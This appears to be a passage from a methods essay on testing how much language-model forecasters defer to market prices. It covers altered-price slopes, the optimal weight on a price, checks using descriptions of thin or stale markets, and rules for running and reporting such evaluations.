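If a model's forecast moves from 0.80 to 0.65 after it sees a price of 0.60, the price has a weight of 0.75, which is the change in the forecast divided by the initial gap between the forecast and the price. This ratio is useless when the first forecast is already close to the price. For example, a move from 0.61 to 0.62 with the same price gives a weight of −1.

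*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), which studies how people use advice, deals with this by fitting a single weight to all the answers, so that cases with a larger gap count for more. It also reports a simpler average that leaves out cases with gaps below five points. Both versions keep the weight between 0 and 1. A test of language models should remove that limit, because it would hide cases where a model overshoots the price or moves away from it.

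The more serious flaw is that the model's first answer is still in context when it gives the second. The model may stick to that answer, or it may respond to the second request as a sign that the answer was wrong. Using two separate conversations solves this, but then the method is just a comparison of the no-price and true-price prompts.

### The altered-price slope

Suppose a model sees a question with a price of 0.40 and answers 0.43. In a separate conversation it sees the same question with a price of 0.80 and answers 0.79. The altered-price slope is the change in the forecast divided by the change in the price:

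(0.79 − 0.43) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.90.

The model's forecast moved by 90% of the change in the price, a slope of 0.9. Copying the price exactly would give a slope of 1, and ignoring it would give a slope of 0.

If the forecast is a weighted average of the price and the model's own estimate, the two answers also determine that estimate. Here it must be 0.70, because 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.43, and the same estimate gives 0.79 for the higher price. The no-price prompt can test this. If the model answers 0.30 when it sees no price, a weighted average doesn't describe its behavior well.

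The closest published measurements come from anchoring experiments, where the slope is the change in the answer per one-point change in the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune result works out to a slope of 0.36. In *Anchors in the Machine*, raising the anchor from 10 to 65 moved the average answer of GPT-2, an early, very weak model, from 39.7 to 44.6, a slope of 0.09. The correct slope is zero for the wheel's meaningless number but well above zero for a market price.

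The slope is much easier to measure than skill because it doesn't depend on outcomes. Nobody has to wait for the events, and the only noise comes from differences between runs and between questions. When Murphy ran one agent five times with the same price in its prompt, its forecasts on market questions had a standard deviation of about 3 points, or 9 points without the agent's running summary of evidence. If the shown prices are 40 points apart, that noise gives the slope on a single question a standard error of 0.11 to 0.33. Over 100 questions, the standard error falls to between 0.01 and 0.03, though real differences between questions would increase it somewhat. The shown prices should also stay away from 0% and 100%, because some systems can't give forecasts that extreme. Murphy's agent, for example, can't submit anything below 2%.

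A slope near 1 isn't an error in itself. A forecaster who follows the odds rule, and whose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, turns a price of 0.40 into a forecast of 0.67 and a price of 0.80 into 0.92. Measured in log-odds, this forecaster's slope is exactly 1, the same as a copier's. (Measured in probabilities it is 0.64, because there is less room to move near 100%.)

Unlike a copier, this forecaster gives answers that differ from the price. So the slope measures how much a forecast depends on the price, but judging whether the departures from the price are any good requires outcomes and a measure such as incremental log-likelihood.

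### How much weight does the price deserve?

Whether 0.90 is too high depends on how good the price is compared with the model's blind forecasts. To estimate this, take past questions of the same kind, have the model forecast them without the price, and find the mixture of forecast and price that would have scored best. The best weight on the price is

1 − M / A,

where A and M are the averages from Tiwari and colleagues' formula. A is the average squared gap between the blind forecast and the price, and M shows how well those gaps point toward the outcome.

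Suppose the blind forecasts typically differ from the price by 20 points, so A is 0.04, and M is 0.008. The best weight on the price is then 0.80. Using a weight of 0.90 instead raises the Brier score by A × (0.90 − 0.80)², or 0.0004. Copying the price outright raises it by 0.0016, and ignoring the price raises it by 0.0256. When prices are good, following them too closely does little harm, so a trainer shouldn't try to lower the slope for its own sake.

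The weight the market price should get is hard to estimate precisely. In *AIA Forecaster*, the interval for the system's weight implies a weight of 0.53 to 0.88 for the price, so a slope of 0.90 would be barely outside that range.

Training also changes how much weight a model should give the price. If the model's blind forecasts improve, that weight should fall, and a slope that stays at 0.90 could go from about right to too high. The calculation therefore needs blind forecasts from each version of the model, based on the same evidence that version has when it sees the price.

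### Describing the market as thin or old

An evaluator can test whether a model follows poor prices less closely by showing it the same two prices under each of two market descriptions. One could describe a busy market whose last trade was an hour ago, and the other a market with only six trades, the last of them 40 days ago. If the slope falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the model is taking the source into account. If it stays at 0.90, the model is probably following the price regardless of its quality. Even with the noisier of Murphy's agents, a fall of 0.20 would reach two standard errors with about 22 questions, before allowing for real differences between questions.

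An experiment on financial advice suggests that models may not adjust enough. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examines how far a model's investment advice should move when a person gives a different answer about their risk tolerance. In the survey data, only 47% of the variation in answers reflected a lasting attitude, and other facts about the person accounted for 21% of the variation. The answer should therefore get a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.33.

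The researchers then added a note to the prompt, apparently warning that these answers are unreliable. Models that took full account of the note would have responded to the answer a third as strongly as before. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77% of its original response, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89%, and five models from other companies kept at least 96%. The models did respond to a note with the opposite message, so they weren't just skipping the notes. An altered-price test should include the same check by adding a version that describes the market as unusually reliable.

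A model might follow any price less closely after reading something discouraging, even if it is irrelevant. An irrelevant description, such as the color of the site's logo, should leave the slope unchanged. Saying that a random-number generator produced the price should bring the slope to zero. Wording each description in several ways would also help, since Kim and colleagues warn that their results may depend on the prompt's wording.

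To estimate how far the slope should fall, researchers can recalculate the deserved weight for thin markets and for old prices, then compare the results with the model's slopes. A version of the model trained only on good prices may well fail this test, because its training never rewarded it for telling good prices from bad ones.

### Running and reporting the test

Several of these rules already have published precedents.

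- Use the same questions in every condition. Across twelve of Murphy's setups, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between setups for only 2.7%. Failed runs need a separate count, because a change of prompt can affect whether a model answers at all. In one of Murphy's early comparisons, a model submitted forecasts on 6% of market questions under one setup and 82% under the other. He left the result out, because each failure had counted as a forecast of 50%.
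- Resample questions, not forecasts. With 200 questions, three versions of a model, four prompts (the true price, no price and two altered prices) and five repeats, the test produces 12,000 forecasts but only 200 outcomes. Ye and colleagues resample whole events, which keeps an event's forecasts from different dates together. Murphy does this by question in some analyses, and notes that his 400 questions include only 355 distinct ones.
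- Fix the time of the price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each model with the last market price before midnight on the model's training cutoff date. If nobody had bet by then, it uses the market's opening probability, which is 50% by default on the site Manifold. That number isn't a crowd forecast, so an altered-price test should leave such markets out.
- Search the logs for leaked prices. Murphy's audit looked for later facts, and extending it to odds and market prices is a new proposal. The report should give the share of questions with a leak and the results without them.
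- Report what submitting the price would have scored. Dominus urges ForecastBench to publish this figure, and Murphy includes a baseline that submits the price without using a language model. For the altered prompts, the comparison should be with the altered price, which is also a new proposal.
- Choose the questions before looking at the forecasts. Afifi and colleagues did this with their subset of undecided questions. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) registered its test conditions and fixed its correction for multiple comparisons beforehand. Over 104 matches, Gemini scored 0.497 and the closing odds 0.498 (lower is better), and no model's lead over the odds survived the correction.

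Choosing questions after seeing the forecasts is especially tempting in a test of copying, because the interesting cases are those where the model moved far from the price. Some of those moves are variation between runs and will shrink when the model answers again. Anyone who wants to study large moves should pick them from one set of runs and measure them in another.
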